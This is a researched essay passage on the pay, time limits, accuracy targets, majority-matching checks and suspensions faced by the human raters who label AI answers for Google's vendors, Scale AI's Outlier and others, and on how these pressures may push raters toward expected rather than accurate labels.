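The fullest recent account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Many rated Google's search results or AI answers for outside vendors. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

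The survey went out on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints or union ties were probably more likely to answer. Both organisations also campaign for better conditions. Some respondents moderated content or wrote it instead of rating AI answers. Nobody checked respondents' labels against an answer key or compared them with labels from less closely supervised raters. Their testimony is good evidence of the rules raters work under and how they say they respond, but not of how accurate their labels are.

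Raters' confidence isn't good evidence that they are accurate. One told the researchers that a chatbot was completely wrong to say ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, but at least one clinical trial has found that ginkgo extract reduces the disorder's symptoms.

### Layers of employers

A person who rates Google's AI answers may work for a staffing agency that supplies GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, links Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each.

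Google told Fraizer that these raters are employees of Hitachi, which is responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google did not say who sets the raters' time limits or accuracy targets, and the raters may not know. One who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor said nobody gave a straight answer about what the metrics were for.

### Five minutes for a task

In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Any extra time was unpaid. Other Telus raters reported earning $14 an hour, and at that rate a rater who takes ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7 an hour.

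This pay rule penalises accountable people for the extra time they tend to take. The penalty matters much more for long answers than for the investment example, where the sum takes a few seconds. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. Skipping a task or passing it on may protect accuracy if the task reaches someone with more time, but if it goes to other raters with the same time limit, the label will eventually come from someone willing to rush.

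Another Outlier project gave workers two hours to make an AI model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. A worker running out of time would have a strong reason to record doubtful misbehavior as real, though the person who described the project did not report doing this.

Short time limits also tempt raters to let a chatbot do the checking. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said raters who didn't know something were told to ask Google's chatbot Gemini instead of researching it themselves. By contrast, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors at OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. A ban may lead raters to hide their use of AI, and then the requester can't tell which labels came from a chatbot.

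In late 2024, Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This probably produces more labels from people who can't tell whether an answer is true.

### Scores that reward the expected answer

Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what scores they needed to stay in good standing. One rater said Telus scores people every week on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target based on documents that did not cover the range of AI answers raters saw.

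A target this high leaves little room for mistakes in the answer key. In the web-page experiment by Kutlu and colleagues, the official ratings were probably wrong for about 4% of pages. At that error rate, a rater who judged every page correctly would score about 96% and miss the target. To score 100%, a rater would have to predict the official answers, including the wrong ones.

Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators have the same 97% target and are no longer allowed to ask each other too many questions. This limit could keep their errors more independent, but it gives a moderator who has misread an unclear rule fewer chances to find out.

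Earlier interviews give more detail about how workers adapt to scores. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) interviewed 55 workers, managers and requesters and read 210 instruction documents. They studied three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina that they call Alamo. Most of the work involved labelling images and short texts, not chatbot answers. They found the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts.

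The three platforms checked workers by showing them an item again, comparing their answers with existing labels, and comparing those answers with other workers' answers. In the last check, the software treated the most common answer as correct. Workers responded with guides for one another on how to match the majority. A guide like this could lead raters to agree on a flattering answer that none of them had checked.

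A worker called Gonzalo, who was labeling hateful posts, described a conflict between the expected answer and his own judgment. He thought the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino might read it differently. He expected the requester to mark any other answer wrong. One instruction document told workers that the requester valued their "individual opinion", then warned that low-quality responses would lead to a ban and no pay.

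Before new projects, Alamo held what staff called criteria alignment meetings, which a quality analyst said were to check that "we all think in the same way". Most workers there said that when they were unsure, they followed the client's opinion because the client knew what the system was for. That is sensible if their job is to extend the client's judgment, but it would defeat the purpose of asking them for independent evidence about facts. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on crowd work, similarly reports that workers assume requesters are better informed and try to judge as the requesters would.

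One former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. Managers often discouraged appeals because of the work involved, and suggested that workers instead raise their average by doing more good tasks. A rater who takes this advice leaves the reviewer's mistake uncorrected, and may give the reviewer's preferred answer next time. None of these workers describes giving way to a forceful colleague in a meeting, and the Outlier case comes closest.

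Workers also left faulty tasks unreported. On one of the Venezuelan platforms, they warned each other to avoid tasks with a bug that marked correct answers as wrong. This protected their scores, but the requester could keep using the task without knowing about the bug.

### Suspensions and appeals

In the 2025 survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended (the report also calls this "nearly a quarter"), and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One Outlier worker appealed, got what looked like an automated reply, and had no work for three months until a manager who knew them had the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason.

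Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform explains little about suspensions because it wants to keep out scammers. The concern is reasonable because gold questions stop working once people can recognise them. Another worker asked how anyone could improve without knowing why their work was rejected. A requester could still explain why it rejected an ordinary label without revealing which items are tests.

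Asking for a reason can seem dangerous to workers. Juan, a worker in Venezuela, lost his account and his unpaid earnings despite a high accuracy score. He did not ask why in the platform's chat channel because he believed asking questions there also led to bans. Díaz and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 94% of crowd workers had done work that was rejected or unpaid, and note that requesters can block workers who give them feedback.

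Outsiders can't easily judge whether such decisions are fair. Coyne finds that developers often give only partial reasons, or none, in their technical reports for how they check raters' work and choose whom to keep.

The table classifies these arrangements by what raters answer for, whether they know the audience's view, and when they learn they will be held accountable.

| Arrangement | What raters answer for | Audience's view | When raters learn of it |
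|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Speed | Known | Before judging |
| Quality-control tasks | Outcome, measured against the expected answer | Partly known from the instructions | Before judging |
| Comparison with other raters | Agreement with the majority | Guessed, or learned from workers' guides | Before judging |
| Criteria alignment meeting | Process, meaning use of the client's criteria | Known | Before judging |
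| Appeal against a rejected label | Their reasons for the label | Known, because the reviewer has rejected it | After judging |
| Unexplained suspension | Unclear | Unknown | After judging |

None of these arrangements matches what Tetlock recommends, which is telling raters in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Unexplained suspensions do leave raters unsure what the audience thinks. But a rater who blames an automated system for the suspension has no thoughtful critic to imagine, so copying other raters may seem safer than looking for weaknesses in their own judgment.

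### Reviews that helped

Some workers had better experiences. At Alamo, team leaders and project managers answered questions about unclear cases, and a team leader called Noah said error scores showed where the team needed more support. Noah helped run this system and had reason to describe it favorably. But requesters told Miceli and Posada that outsourcing companies like Alamo produced better data than the cheaper platforms, partly because teams stayed together and could discuss problems with project managers.

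This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review. Alamo paid a regular wage, while the platforms paid by the task, so Alamo's workers could stop to ask a question without losing money. The requesters were also giving their opinion of the quality, and they may have meant only that the labels matched their instructions.

### Unknown to the public, well known to the requester

Many raters sign confidentiality agreements, and one said that confidentiality made it hard to describe the job on a résumé. Most of those quoted in the 2025 report stayed anonymous to avoid retaliation, but the companies they work for can track their speed, scores and errors. Raters therefore get little credit outside the company for careful work, but can lose their income if the company is dissatisfied.

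Even a small risk of suspension can outweigh the pay for a label. At the survey's median of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, a rater suspended for 13 weeks loses $5,655. If an unexpected answer raises the chance of such a suspension by one in a thousand, the expected loss is $5.66, more than four times the $1.25 pay for a five-minute task. The risk feels larger to people with few other options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals and recent graduates who struggle to find jobs.

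This fear could lead raters to choose flattering answers if they expect the company to punish unfriendly choices, or to avoid them if they expect it to punish missed errors. No outsider will see their labels and object, whereas contributors to Community Notes have a public record.

Raters have also had trouble comparing experiences. In early 2025, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after raters had used them to circulate a union survey about pay and conditions. Ricardo Levario, who helped circulate it, told Fortune (2025) that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired". He lost his job that February, hours after the head of human resources answered his whistleblower complaint. These disputes were about pay and organising, not labels, but raters who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be slower to report a fault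 in the guidelines.

A requester can give up some of this power. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects graded documents for $35 an hour. The researchers wrote the questions and guidelines, but a separate team recruited the contractors, checked their work and handled all contact with them. This team could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the methods under test, such as failing attention checks or often disagreeing with other raters. It excluded one person. Including that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

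The researchers therefore could not drop a contractor for producing unwelcome results. But contractors who knew the rules still had a reason to side with the majority, even when they thought it was wrong.
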